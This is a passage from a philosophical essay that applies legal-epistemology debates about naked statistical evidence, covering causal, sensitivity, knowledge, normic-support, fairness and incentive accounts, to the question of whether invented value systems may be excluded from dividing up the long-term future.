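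The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, thinks the problem extends well beyond courts. In one of his examples, people carry 100 televisions out of an electronics store during a riot, only one of which anyone paid for, and the police catch Joe with one of them. It would be wrong to convict Joe on these figures. Smith thinks it would also be wrong to tell Joe's employer that he is a thief, or even to believe it privately, though one could perhaps justifiably believe that he very likely is. If Smith is right, a body that divides up the long-term future cannot escape the problem by saying it is not a court. But his concession might help such a body, which could say that it excludes value systems only for being very likely dangerous.

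### Two systems with the same record

Two invented value systems show what the five answers would mean for exclusion. Adherents of both ask for a share of the long-term future, and neither group has ever had power over anyone. System A comes from a region where 9 in 10 of the other systems caused grave suffering once their adherents gained power, and nobody has examined A's doctrines. System B has a doctrine requiring followers to torture dissenters. Of the other systems with such a doctrine, 9 in 10 also caused grave suffering once their adherents gained power, and nobody knows anything else about B.

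A probabilist using raw frequencies would put *p* at 0.9 for both systems and treat them alike. Many people would feel that this misses something, because only B's class is defined by a feature that could produce the harm.

Every system in B's class has the command, but one in ten did no grave harm. Perhaps the adherents of those systems read the command as a metaphor, or had stopped obeying it generations earlier. So someone who knows only B's class knows what B commands, but not whether its adherents act on it.

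### Thomson's causal connection

In 1986 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence is individualized when it has an appropriate causal connection to the alleged act. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, explains that the causation can run in either direction. A gambling debt may help cause a theft, and the theft may leave fingerprints. The evidence and the act can also have a common cause. If a man screamed abuse at a police officer one evening, that is some evidence that he attacked a pedestrian later that night, because the same fit of rage could explain both. Thomson thought that such evidence provides a guarantee, which odds alone never do. A lottery ticket can win despite the odds against it, whereas the draw itself causes a newspaper to print the winning number.

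This gives the usual verdict in the blue bus case. If the witness is right, she reported a blue bus because one was in front of her. The company's market share has no such connection with the accident, since it would have been the same no matter whose bus hit the victim.

But bare statistics are sometimes causally connected to the act. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann describes Sarah, who cannot afford a stadium ticket and is walking to the pub to watch the game when she sees many people gatecrashing and joins them. The only evidence against her is a security photograph and the fact that 70 percent of the people inside were gatecrashers. Blome-Tillmann aimed the example at a rival account, but Gardiner uses a nearly identical one against Thomson. The crowd tempted Sarah much as a debt might tempt a thief, yet the court has no better case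 against her than against anyone else in the stadium. Gardiner suggests a possible reply, which is that the 70 percent counts against Sarah because she was inside, not because the crowd tempted her, and would count equally against someone who had planned to gatecrash for weeks.

That reply helps to separate the two value systems. B's command would lead adherents to torture people, and it is also the reason for suspicion, because it puts B in a class with a bad record. A's region may have nothing to do with how its adherents would behave. If cruel neighbors have influenced them, A is in Sarah's position, because there is a causal connection but the class record would look just as bad without it.

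Gardiner would not necessarily accept the class record even for B. In one of her examples against Thomson, a religion's tenets contribute both to its overall rate of domestic violence and to a particular act of violence. She thinks the rate still seems an illegitimate basis for a verdict. But a court would be judging one believer, who may have ignored the tenets, while exclusion is a decision about the value system that contains them. It seems fairer to hold a doctrine against the system than against an individual follower.

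Exclusion also requires evidence about future conduct. If B's adherents are going to torture someone, the torture cannot have caused any evidence that exists today, the way a crime leaves a fingerprint. A present cause of the later torture would be evidence, as the gambling debt is, and the obvious candidate is B's doctrine. But nobody can observe a doctrine directly, so outsiders have only what it has produced so far, such as sermons, rulebooks and the way adherents talk about dissenters. These are evidence of later torture, even if they do not cause it, because the same doctrine would produce both, as rage produced both the shouting and the attack. Nobody has shown that A's region has a similar connection with A's future conduct.

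Even so, B's sermons guarantee nothing, and it is unclear what Thomson meant by a guarantee. Gardiner mentions a witness who thinks the culprit wore sandals but cannot remember the incident well. The sandals may have caused her belief, but the belief is still poor evidence. Thomson's definition has a deeper problem if the defendant is innocent. His guilt then caused nothing, so by that definition there is no individualized evidence against him, although innocent people do leave fingerprints at crime scenes. The problem is even worse for future harm. Nobody can yet say whether B's sermons share a cause with later torture, because the torture may never happen.

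One solution is to charge B with a present disposition. Just as a vase is fragile before anyone drops it, B's adherents may already be disposed to torture dissenters, even if they never get the chance. Such a disposition can already cause sermons. But proving it would show only that B is dangerous, and anyone who insists on a guarantee of actual harm could never exclude a value system before the harm occurred.

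Thomson also wanted individualized evidence to single out one suspect. Suppose a witness saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man kill somebody, and 100 men in the world fit that description. Thomson thought the testimony was not yet individualized evidence against any of them. Gardiner finds this requirement too strict for courts, and it makes even less sense for value systems, because there is no single culprit to find. B is no safer if twenty other systems have the same command.

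A probabilist can accept most of this account. Lee-Stronach builds on Thomson's analysis to add causal reasoning to the statistics. That reasoning might give A and B different probabilities even though the raw frequencies are the same.

### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues replace causation with sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, take the idea from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers treat sensitivity as necessary for knowledge. If the bus had been red, the eyewitness would probably not have said it was blue, and a court that relied on the eyewitness would not have blamed the Blue Bus Company. A court that relied on market share would have blamed the company anyway.

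It is important that the test applies to the court's belief and not to the evidence. In a rodeo where 300 of 1,000 spectators paid, one more honest spectator would have made it 301. So if John gatecrashed, the exact figure of 300 depends on his having done so, and the evidence is technically sensitive to his guilt. Blome-Tillmann notes that the court would still have believed John guilty at 301, so asking about the belief avoids the problem. (It does not arise for value systems anyway, because a candidate that has never had power is not part of its own class record.)

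Sarah's case is harder to avoid. If she had not gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub, no camera would have photographed her in the stadium, and nobody would have sued her. The court's belief that she gatecrashed is therefore sensitive, although the evidence is as purely statistical as in the original rodeo case. Blome-Tillmann adds Hannah, who was the first person over the fence and inspired all the others. Without her there would have been no gatecrashers and no lawsuit, so the belief that she gatecrashed is also sensitive, yet it still seems unjust to find her liable on the head count.

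Blome-Tillmann also objects that no false belief can be sensitive. If the standard of proof required sensitive beliefs, no wrongful verdict could meet it, however convincing the evidence. But courts sometimes do everything right and still convict an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues reply that sensitivity is the mark of good individualized evidence and that even good statistical evidence lacks it. They think sensitivity matters legally because of its effect on people's incentives, not for its own sake.

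The belief that System A is dangerous fails the sensitivity test, because if A were harmless, it would still come from the same region and people would still have excluded it. The result changes if we suppose that A's founders enjoyed cruelty and moved to the region because they had heard that nobody there would object. If they had been gentle, they would have settled elsewhere and nobody would have held the region's record against them, so the belief is now sensitive. But if the people who exclude A don't know its founders' motives, their reasons are no better than before.

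The belief that System B would torture dissenters is probably not sensitive if it rests only on the class. If B had been harmless because it lacked the command to torture, it would have been in a different class, and nobody would have excluded it for torture. If B had been harmless because its adherents ignored the command, the class record would have counted against it just the same. The second possibility seems more realistic, because every harmless system in B's class had the command. The belief that B endorses torture probably is sensitive, since people who read B's rulebook would not have found the command if it had not been there. On this account, then, the decision-makers would have adequate evidence if endorsing torture were itself enough for exclusion, but not if they had to show that B's adherents would act on the doctrine.

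### Knowledge

Gardiner's chapter on knowledge gives a simpler explanation. Legal proof requires knowledge that the defendant is culpable, and bare statistics cannot provide that knowledge. A person with a ticket in a huge lottery does not know that it lost until someone announces the result, and a juror who knows only a bus company's market share does not know whose bus it was. But people cannot know what is false, so wrongful verdicts pose the same problem for this account as for sensitivity. According to Fratantonio's survey of the accounts in *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes*, Blome-Tillmann answers that the evidence need only make it probable that the court knows the defendant is culpable.

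The philosopher Sarah Moss argues instead that to find a company liable on the preponderance of the evidence, the fact-finder must know that it is *probably* liable. This means having a degree of confidence above one half that itself amounts to knowledge. A court could then know that the bus was probably blue and still be wrong about its color, so an honest mistake can meet the standard.

Moss relies on a moral norm, the rule of consideration, to explain why jurors who have evidence of a 70 percent market share do not know that the bus was probably blue. Roughly, people judging someone should keep in mind that this person might be an exception to the statistics, and if they cannot rule that out, they lack the knowledge they need. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account depends crucially on this norm, and rejects it. If the account rests entirely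 on the norm, the objection to naked statistics is partly moral, and it is not clear that the evidence is the wrong kind.

Pardo (2026) makes a more practical objection in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, which is that American courts often treat claims as proved when nobody has the knowledge Moss requires. A jury might reasonably find the plaintiff's explanation better than the defendant's without knowing that its probability is above one half. On Moss's account the plaintiff would then have to lose, which puts more of the risk of error on plaintiffs than the civil standard is meant to.

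Moss's version suits decisions about the future fairly well, since it is easier to know that something will probably happen than to know that it will. Her rule of consideration applies to people rather than value systems, but excluding A affects its adherents. They could fairly ask others to consider that A may be unlike its neighbors, and the regional record cannot rule this out. B's adherents could say that they might ignore the command, and ask others to consider this. Someone who knew that they took the command seriously could probably know that B is likely to cause torture, but someone who knew only that it was in their rulebook would have a weaker claim to know this.

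### Ruling out the alternatives

Courts can also treat proof as a process of elimination. Pardo describes Gardiner's 2019 account, in which the party with the burden of proof must rule out the relevant ways its claim could be false. The civil standard covers only the most significant of these, including the ways such claims usually turn out to be false and those a judge would most expect to see. A criminal court would have to consider more remote possibilities.

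The claim against the Blue Bus Company would most obviously be false if another company's bus hit the victim. Market share makes this less likely but gives no reason to dismiss the possibility in this case, whereas a witness who saw a blue bus does. The account also fits the real decision in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* rather well, since a chartered bus was improbable but nobody had ruled it out. The account could also explain why courts accept a doctor's process of elimination in toxic tort cases.

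Pardo thinks Gardiner's account still sets too high a standard. In American civil trials, the parties put forward competing explanations, and the jury need not consider others. It also need not rule out the defendant's explanation, only find the plaintiff's more plausible. If the plaintiff's explanation is somewhat better but the defendant's remains quite possible, the plaintiff should win under the civil standard, but on Gardiner's account she might not.

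It is also unclear how to decide which alternatives are relevant. If rarity makes a possibility irrelevant, then one company's market share of 99.9 percent would make the other company's bus irrelevant, and the account would be close to probabilism. If rarity does not matter, the account needs another criterion, and people who disagree about a value system will probably disagree about that criterion too.

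This account gives the clearest contrast between the two systems. The most obvious way the charge against A could be false is that A does not teach what its neighbors teach. Nobody has checked, so even a low standard would protect A. The charge against B would be false in the same way if B did not really command torture, but the evidence already rules that out. The main remaining possibility is that the command is a dead letter. B's lack of power is not much of a defense, because a share of the future would give it power. Whether anyone must also show that the command is not a dead letter depends on the standard. If wrongful inclusion is much worse than wrongful exclusion, the standard could be low enough to exclude B without showing this.

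### Normic support

Martin Smith looks instead at what would need explaining if a verdict turned out to be wrong. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the claim were false than if it were true. If ticket 72 wins a lottery, its owner may be amazed, but the win needs no special explanation. If someone seems to see a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, something must explain the mistake, such as a dog in disguise or a trick of the light. Likewise, if a witness reports a blue bus and it was red, she must have lied or made a mistake, or the bus must have had a misleading logo. But if 90 percent of the buses are blue and a red one hits someone, no special explanation is needed.

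On this account a court can do everything right and still be wrong, because evidence can normically support a false claim. The account therefore avoids the problem facing sensitivity and simple versions of the knowledge account. But Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, argues that bare statistics can give normic support too. In one example, climate change threatens 98 percent of insects but not the bark beetle. People would naturally ask what is special about the bark beetle, but they would not ask for an explanation if an insect picked at random happened to be among the safe 2 percent. So perhaps the rodeo statistics seem so weak only because the organizers picked their defendant at random.

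Blome-Tillmann's Political Gatecrasher case removes the random choice. Luis is a 22-year-old political science student who attended a bullfight where 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. According to flyers in the arena, activists against bullfighting organized the gatecrashing. In surveys, 86 percent of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83 percent of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. Luis's attendance would need explaining if he had bought a ticket, but not if he had gatecrashed as a protester. The statistics therefore seem to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed, but it would still be wrong to find him liable.

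The bark beetle example is a problem for anyone who wants to protect System A, because a value system resembles a species more than it resembles a randomly chosen spectator. If nearly every system from a region caused grave suffering and A's adherents treated everyone well, historians would want to know why. The regional record might then normically support the charge against A. This seems to depend on a suspicion that something about the region made its systems cruel. If the class were instead the systems whose names begin with the same letter as A's, a harmless exception would need no explanation, however high the percentage of harmful ones. So Smith's account protects A only if its label is incidental.

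For B, there is normic support even if people might no longer obey the command. If people accept an order to torture dissenters, gain power over some and then leave them alone, their behavior needs explaining. "They stopped believing in it" would be a good explanation, but Smith's definition requires only that an explanation be needed. It is therefore easier to condemn B under a normic support test than under a sensitivity test.

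### When bare statistics might be enough

Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, tries to save Smith's approach. One might reply to Blome-Tillmann that Luis's presence needs an explanation either way, and that one is just harder to find if he paid. Silva therefore constructs a tougher case, in which Luis belongs to the Jones family, who have protested at almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security guards almost always recognize family members and refuse them entry, and those refused then almost always gatecrash. As far as anyone knows, Luis has never been to a bullfight before, but nine months after one event the organizers find photographs of him in the stands. If he paid, there must be some explanation of how he got past the guards. So there is normic support for the claim that he gatecrashed, yet Silva thinks it would be unjust to hold him liable because of his family's history.

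Silva compares this with a case in which statistics do seem to be enough. Someone who has seen his mother lock her car thousands of times knows that she almost never forgets. If he calls her and learns that she is at the grocery store, he can reasonably conclude that the car is locked. The difference is that he knows of a disposition his mother has, whereas people know at most that Luis was disposed to *become* the sort of person who gatecrashes bullfights.

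Silva calls the relevant dispositions goal-directed, meaning that a thing needs them to work properly, as a heart needs a disposition to pump blood. A properly functioning person has a disposition to act on her choices, and if she regularly chooses to lock her car, she also has a disposition to lock it. Silva's standard of proof requires that the claim be probable enough and that knowledge of somebody's goal-directed dispositions give it normic support. Bare statistics can meet this standard if they reveal such a disposition. Eyewitness testimony meets it because people have a goal-directed disposition to see things correctly.

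This handles the prison yard case well. A prosecutor who knows only that 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked the guard knows nothing about the character of the one on trial. The same idea is a little strained when applied to the eyewitness, since the relevant disposition there is the witness's, not the defendant's. Silva also starts from the judgment that Luis's family history should not count against him, then looks for an epistemic difference that gives this result. Someone who thinks profiling Luis is unfair for moral reasons may not need that difference.

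System A is at best like Luis. If it developed among cruel systems, it may have acquired their habits, but nobody knows whether it did. The answer for System B depends on whether its adherents have chosen to obey the command. If they have, they are like the mother with her car, and one can expect them to act on their choice. If they merely inherited a text, they might still become torturers, but it is hard to say they already have the disposition to torture.

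Silva discusses masking, in which a disposition exists but does not show. A fragile glass will not break if it is in protective packaging, and a prisoner with a history of attacking guards might behave himself if he is about to be released. B's adherents might likewise leave dissenters alone if they would lose their share for harming anyone, though they would still be disposed to torture people. Someone who wants to exclude B therefore has to explain why such a condition would not be enough, and the class record may not help, because few past systems may have held power on those terms.

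### Doubts about the whole project

It is not safe to assume, as these accounts all do, that courts treat statistics and testimony differently, or that the difference is about knowledge or something like it. Enoch and Fisher themselves cite cases in which courts relied on statistics. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz*, a yellow truck with a Hertz logo caused an accident, and Hertz owned 90 percent of the yellow trucks with that logo. A Michigan appeals court presumed that Hertz owned this one. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed juries to infer that a defendant's heroin was smuggled because more than 98 percent of the heroin in the country was smuggled. Smith warns against assuming that every case with a percentage in it is purely statistical, and the logo on the truck is a fact about that truck. But B's command is a fact about B in much the same way, so *Kaminsky* may be a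 better guide to B than the blue bus case is.

Pardo goes further and denies that American law makes any general distinction between statistical and other evidence. His main example is *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), in which the Supreme Court accepted a group average as sufficient evidence for the claims of individual plaintiffs. Defenders of sensitivity answered that their account covered only cases like the blue bus. Pardo replies that they had promised a general solution, and that *Tyson Foods* raises the same worry as the blue bus case.

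Pardo also thinks there was never a paradox to solve. One appears only if we assume that a 70 percent market share has an evidential strength of 70 percent, and that the civil standard is a threshold of 50 percent. He rejects both assumptions. On his view, courts compare explanations of what happened, and the blue bus story gives too little information to do this. That would also explain why philosophers have not agreed on an answer after so many attempts.

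Systems A and B are open to the same criticism, since no sensible body would decide about A without asking what it teaches, or about B without asking whether its followers take its commands seriously. Pardo's approach would still distinguish the two systems without a special category of evidence. B's accusers can argue that its followers will do what it commands, and its defenders can answer that the followers ignore the command. A's accusers can cite a percentage but offer no explanation of why A would hurt anyone.

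Fratantonio accepts, for the sake of argument, that courts should find against the bus company on testimony but not on market share. She then asks whether any purely epistemic account can explain why. She first questions the comparison between verdicts and lottery tickets. People's intuitions about lotteries are less stable than philosophers assume, and one experiment she cites found that people see more justification for believing a ticket lost when the lottery is large. Whether a belief about a lottery is reasonable is also a different question from whether a verdict is just, and there is no obvious reason why one standard should answer both.

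Fratantonio also thinks the debate over naked statistics needs a "value-turn": an account must identify something valuable that testimony has and statistics lack, and show that its value explains the difference between the verdicts. She examines three recent accounts, including relevant alternatives and a version of normic support, and argues that none meets all of her requirements. This demand is hard to satisfy for value systems. If the records of A's region and B's doctrine are equally reliable, excluding either system prevents torture equally often. The people at risk have no obvious reason to care whether the decision-makers' belief was sensitive, or whether an error would have needed explaining. A's adherents may still have a complaint, but it could be about unfair treatment rather than what anyone knew.

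## The case that judging by class is unfair or removes incentives

A spectator who loses in court only because most of the crowd cheated can complain of unfair treatment, whether or not the court's evidence was adequate. In *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security*, Adams (2023) thinks this moral complaint explains people's reactions better than a purely epistemic account does, because it accounts for the moral reasons people give for refusing to make the Blue Bus Company pay. Adams finds similar complaints in earlier legal writing. Thomson objected that a verdict based on odds leaves the defendant's fate to luck, and Tribe objected that it sacrifices his rights to public safety. The legal philosopher Hock Lai Ho wrote that "we gamble on the facts at his expense."

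Adherents of a value system could say much the same if others excluded it because of its type. A practical objection is also that people have less reason to behave well if good behavior cannot save them from exclusion.

### Departing from the pattern

Wasserman (1991), in *The Morality of Statistical Proof and the Risk of Mistaken Liability*, based the objection to statistical evidence on autonomy. Pundik's *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* summarizes the argument: a court that relies on statistics treats the litigant as a predetermined mechanism rather than a person who can decide for himself what to do. Pundik's example is Hatter, a football fan whom a club sues because nine in ten spectators at a match sneaked in. Hatter could have bought a ticket whatever the others did. When a court relies on an eyewitness, it is at least responding to something the defendant chose to do.

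The legal scholar Zuckerman called such verdicts a form of corporate liability, at odds with the legal system's commitment to individualized justice. Enoch and Fisher cite a similar view from Lea Brilmayer and Lewis Kornhauser, who held in 1978 that morality requires us to judge individuals by their own conduct.

Statistical evidence doesn't clearly deny anyone's autonomy. Someone can think Hatter probably sneaked in without thinking that he had to, since nine in ten spectators may each have freely chosen to sneak in. Pundik finds both accounts promising but thinks they have substantial deficiencies.

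Autonomy might matter more in decisions about the future. Hatter had already made his choice when the club sued him. System A, however, is the invented value system from a region where 9 in 10 of the other systems caused grave suffering, and its adherents have never had power over anyone, so they have not yet chosen how to treat people in their power. If others exclude A because neighboring systems caused suffering, A's adherents will never get to make that choice.

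Wasserman's autonomy argument, however, is about people. A doctrine cannot choose to differ from related doctrines, although the people who hold it can reinterpret, reform or ignore it. So the argument applies only where excluding a value system means judging a person.

### Judging the system and judging its holders

Suppose the people dividing up the future refuse to give Clara a galaxy because she follows System B, whose doctrine requires followers to torture dissenters. They have used the record of other systems with that command to infer that B is dangerous, and Clara's faith in B to infer that she would do what it requires. Either inference could be wrong. If 9 in 10 such systems caused grave suffering, but only a third of the adherents of those nine took part, a random adherent would have about a 30 percent chance of taking part.

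The autonomy argument has little force against the inference about B, because people can object to a command to torture without predicting what any particular believer will do. It has much more force against the inference about Clara, who may have decided long ago that no decent person would obey such a command. With System A, the unfairness starts earlier, because nobody has examined A's doctrines and its adherents are held responsible for what their neighbors believed and did. Zuckerman's complaint about corporate liability fits them well.

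However, a galaxy full of B's adherents could be dangerous despite the 30 percent figure. A few willing torturers can do a great deal of harm if everyone else ignores what they do, and in this example 9 in 10 such systems caused grave suffering even though most of their adherents took no part. A low risk from each individual is a good reason to let Clara have an ordinary job or a vote, but a much weaker reason to let a community of B's adherents govern themselves and everyone born among them.

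Decision-makers could also exclude B without judging Clara's character. They could rule that nobody may run a galaxy according to B's doctrine, and still give Clara one to use for other purposes. But if she could secretly build B's prisons once she was a thousand light-years away, nobody could enforce the rule, and people would be tempted to refuse her the galaxy instead. How unfair exclusion is to individual holders therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can supervise them afterward.

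### When a mistake costs some groups more

In *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, Bolinger argues that the evidence a court needs depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call such views moral encroachment because they let moral considerations affect what looks like a question about evidence alone.

On Bolinger's account, it is reasonable to settle a question, meaning to stop looking for evidence and act as though the answer were certain, only if further evidence is unlikely to change the estimate much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to what one should do. Estimates from class records change easily. If 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, then Alex, who was one of the 100, is probably guilty. But if Alex turns out to be a pacifist, and only 5 percent of pacifists ever take part in an assault,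 the 95 percent is no longer a good guide. The estimate for System A is at least as easy to change, since one day spent reading its scriptures could overturn it.

How serious a mistake is depends on what defines the group. Bolinger thinks people have an especially strong complaint if a rule makes them more likely to be falsely convicted because of something they did not choose, such as race or height. Their complaint may be equally strong if they chose the trait but are morally entitled to it, and Bolinger gives religion as an example. Gang membership and wearing a uniform are different, because people can avoid them or have no particular right to them.

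It also matters how long people stay in the group and how often others use their membership against them. A witness's very specific description exposes some set of people to suspicion once, while a rule about a race or a religion exposes the same people repeatedly. Even those who never go to court may worry or start avoiding public places and government offices. For this reason, Bolinger does not exempt individualized evidence. If eyewitnesses misidentify Black men more often than they misidentify other people, Black men have the same complaint about eyewitnesses. Likewise, if inspectors of value systems tend to mistake unfamiliar rituals for dangerous ones, small foreign religions could fairly object to inspections as well as to class records.

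Most value systems seem more like religions than uniforms. They are often central to how people live, and a permanent exclusion would burden the same community in every later decision. A's adherents have an even stronger complaint, because they did not choose the region where their system developed.

B's adherents are a harder case. They may be entitled to believe in B without penalty, but that would not by itself entitle them to run a galaxy by it. They have also supplied some of the evidence against themselves by publicly professing a duty to torture dissenters, which is a little like confessing in advance. Bolinger argues that an innocent person who freely signs a confession has less reason to complain when others believe it, because he could easily have avoided giving them that evidence. The comparison is weaker for someone who grew up in B and would lose her family if she disowned the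 command, since Bolinger counts behavior as avoidable only if avoiding it is not too burdensome.

The legal scholar Peter Tillers suspected that rules against class evidence come from wishful thinking about how fair the world is. He also objected that a strict demand for specific evidence would forbid inferences from a person's own past behavior. Bolinger answers that a court must consider who bears its mistakes as well as how many it makes, and that class records about race or religion are usually weak evidence anyway. The second point may not apply to value systems, because a doctrine that commands torture is fairly good evidence of what a government devoted to it would do, even if a religion may be poor evidence of who committed a burglary.

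### Random picking

Neither A nor Hatter seems to have been singled out for anything in particular. *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence* treats random picking as the defining feature of bare statistics, and as the reason they are not about the individual in the way an eyewitness report is. On this account, the legal puzzles seem paradoxical only because their details obscure the random picking to varying degrees.

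*The Incompatibility of Due Process and Naked Statistical Evidence*, a 2015 note in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, turns a similar idea into a legal rule. At Cohen's rodeo, 501 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid, so if a court finds 502 of them liable, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong. Some American appeals courts already bar prosecutors from using contradictory theories to convict two people of a crime that only one of them can have committed, and the note applies the same principle to the rodeo. The 502nd defendant could object that the organizers' claims contradict the facts they have admitted. But the evidence against the first defendant was the same, so it would be arbitrary to protect only the later ones. The note concludes that a court may not find even one member of a group liable on evidence that applies equally to every member, if it is impossible that all of them are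 liable.

That rule does not apply neatly to value systems. In the rodeo case, the group of spectators is fixed and the number of cheats is agreed. The 9 in 10 figure for A's region describes systems that have already held power, and nobody knows how many of the others are harmless. If ten unexamined systems from the region each have an independent 90 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that all ten are dangerous is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Excluding them all would probably wrong somebody, but it would not contradict any known fact. If a probable mistake somewhere were enough to forbid a policy, courts could not use eyewitnesses either.

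The complaint about random picking still holds in a simpler form. The argument for excluding A would work equally well with the name of any unexamined neighbor in place of A's. A's adherents did come forward and ask for a share, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because the case against them would have been the same if they had been picked at random. The case against B would also apply to any other system with the same command, but it would still have to cite something that B teaches.

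The note grants that its defense becomes less persuasive as guilt becomes more likely. Similarly, Adams observes that courts now commonly convict on a DNA match alone, and that few people object even though such evidence is explicitly statistical. Perhaps a high enough probability overcomes the unfairness, but hardly any class record of value systems will come close to the certainty of a DNA match.

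### Who could be wronged

A value system has no interests of its own, so excluding it cannot wrong it in the way a false verdict wrongs a defendant. Philosophers do discuss a principle of equity among moral theories, but it is a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, not a right to equal treatment for the theories. It assumes that the stakes of a given choice are equal under every theory. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, argues that the method is arbitrary and can give inconsistent results. Even if it worked as a way to weigh theories against each other, nobody would owe the theories anything.

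The clearest candidates for unfair treatment are the people who now hold an excluded value system. They would lose any chance to direct part of the future toward what they care about most, and in A's case they would lose it because of what strangers did.

If the exclusion is permanent, people who reform A three centuries from now will still suffer for a record that others compiled before they were born. Their complaint could be stronger than that of present holders, since they had no chance to argue against the decision. But exclusion may also determine who the future holders are. Someone who would have joined A but instead grows up happily with other beliefs does not seem to have grounds for complaint.

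Wrongly excluding A can also harm beings who never held any doctrine, such as animals that A's adherents would have protected and everybody else neglects. If A's adherents would have created billions of happy people, it is less clear that anyone is wronged, because those people will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to create someone can wrong them. These beings have no particular complaint about class records, since an animal that loses its protector is equally badly off whether the excluders relied on a percentage or on a mistaken witness. Only A's adherents can object that the evidence was unfair, but everyone else's losses still count when assessing the harm of wrongful exclusion.

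### Why behave well if it earns nothing?

Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They imagine parents choosing between two criminal court systems for their children to live under. One requires knowledge of guilt to convict. The other bases its verdicts on less respectable reasons but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think parents should prefer the more accurate system, so they look for a practical objection to statistical evidence instead.

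One argument about incentives comes from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of a defendant's bad character. A man deciding whether to commit a crime today cannot change the character he already has. If courts will convict him because of it, he has less reason to refrain. The same reasoning applies to John, who is outside a stadium deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98 percent of the people inside have sneaked in and courts accept this as proof, John will lose in court even if he pays. If hardly anyone has sneaked in, he will win even if he doesn't pay. Either way, the prospect of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

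A value system's adherents could reason like John. Let *V* be what a share of the future is worth to them, and let *g* be what they would gain by breaking their bargains or continuing some cruel practice. Good conduct pays if

(chance of exclusion if they behave badly − chance of exclusion if they behave well) × *V* > *g*.

If others exclude them purely by type, both chances are 1 and the left side is zero, so even a tiny gain from cruelty is worth taking. If an inspector judges them by conduct and is right 80 percent of the time, and others follow the verdict, the chances are 0.8 and 0.2. Good conduct is then worth 0.6*V*, which could be an enormous incentive if *V* is a galaxy.

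Looking at conduct does not by itself guarantee this incentive. In the earlier example of a type in which 85 percent of systems caused grave suffering, a favorable report from the inspector still left a 59 percent chance of harm. An unfavorable report would raise that chance to 96 percent. With Blackstone's threshold of 91 percent, only an unfavorable report leads to exclusion, so adherents have a reason to earn a favorable one. With a threshold of 10 percent, they are excluded whatever the inspector reports. The chance of harm would fall below 10 percent only if their conduct were more than about 51 times as likely to come from a harmless system as from a harmful one. A decision-maker who combines a very bad class record with a very low threshold may therefore give no more incentive than one who ignores conduct.

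Adherents who expect to be excluded whatever they do may also stop bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example with animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who value nature in other ways. If the two groups fight for control, each can expect a value of 50. If the welfarists instead agree to use the methods that least damage what the ecologists care about, each group gets 60 for certain. But if the welfarists announce that they will exclude the ecologists however they behave, the ecologists would get nothing by accepting this and could still expect 50 by fighting. A small sect with no chance of winning is less of a threat, but its adherents would gain even less from keeping their promises.

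*Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) recommends helping groups with other values when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless those groups prove uncooperative. This policy avoids this problem because help depends on what a group does, so its adherents can lose that help by cheating.

### Replies to the incentive argument

Avraham, in *On Statistics and Law*, thinks the argument fails in the bus case. Drivers for the blue company would still have a reason to be careful, because nobody can sue the company unless there is an accident. Drivers for the red company would still have to worry about eyewitnesses. Courts also award damages to compensate victims, which is worthwhile even if it deters nobody. Avraham concedes that the argument is stronger in the gatecrasher and prisoner cases.

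Type-based exclusion is more like the gatecrasher case than the blue bus case. A blue bus driver can avoid a lawsuit by not hitting anyone, but A's adherents would face exclusion without having hurt anyone. They could not even protect themselves as John could, by going home and having an alibi. There is also no victim yet to compensate.

A better reply is that some types are easy to leave. If people exclude B for commanding torture, B's adherents have a strong and desirable incentive to abolish the command, because doing so lets them avoid exclusion. Adherents who stopped obeying it generations ago should find this fairly easy, while those who intend to torture people will be reluctant. A's adherents have no such option, because they cannot change where their system came from. The incentive argument is therefore much stronger against exclusion based on origin or reputation than against exclusion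 based on a harmful doctrine.

But a group can change its doctrine without changing its behavior. B's leaders might delete one sentence from the rulebook and keep the prisons open. Other communities might consider their text sacred and refuse to delete a sentence they have ignored for centuries. A rule based only on the text would reward B's leaders and punish the harmless traditionalists. It would also give those who keep the sentence no reason to treat dissenters better.

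Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, argue that Enoch and colleagues' discussion of incentives goes wrong in important ways, and that toxic torts offer a much better incentive-based case for liability based on statistics. If nobody can trace a particular cancer to a factory's chemical, a court can hold the owners liable only on statistical evidence. If the owners know that the court will reject such evidence, they lose their reason to be careful. Value systems could present the same difficulty, because adherents who expect others to judge them only on individualized evidence may try to hide that evidence.

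Incentives also work only while people have something to lose. A sect could behave well for fifty years to get its galaxy, then become cruel as soon as nobody could take it back. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2014), Kaplow treats burdens of proof separately for settings that regulate future conduct and settings that provide incentives beforehand. Exclusion seems mainly meant to regulate future conduct. If so, the loss of incentives is a real drawback, but people might reasonably accept it to keep an irreversible power away from someone dangerous.

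### When other people would be the victims

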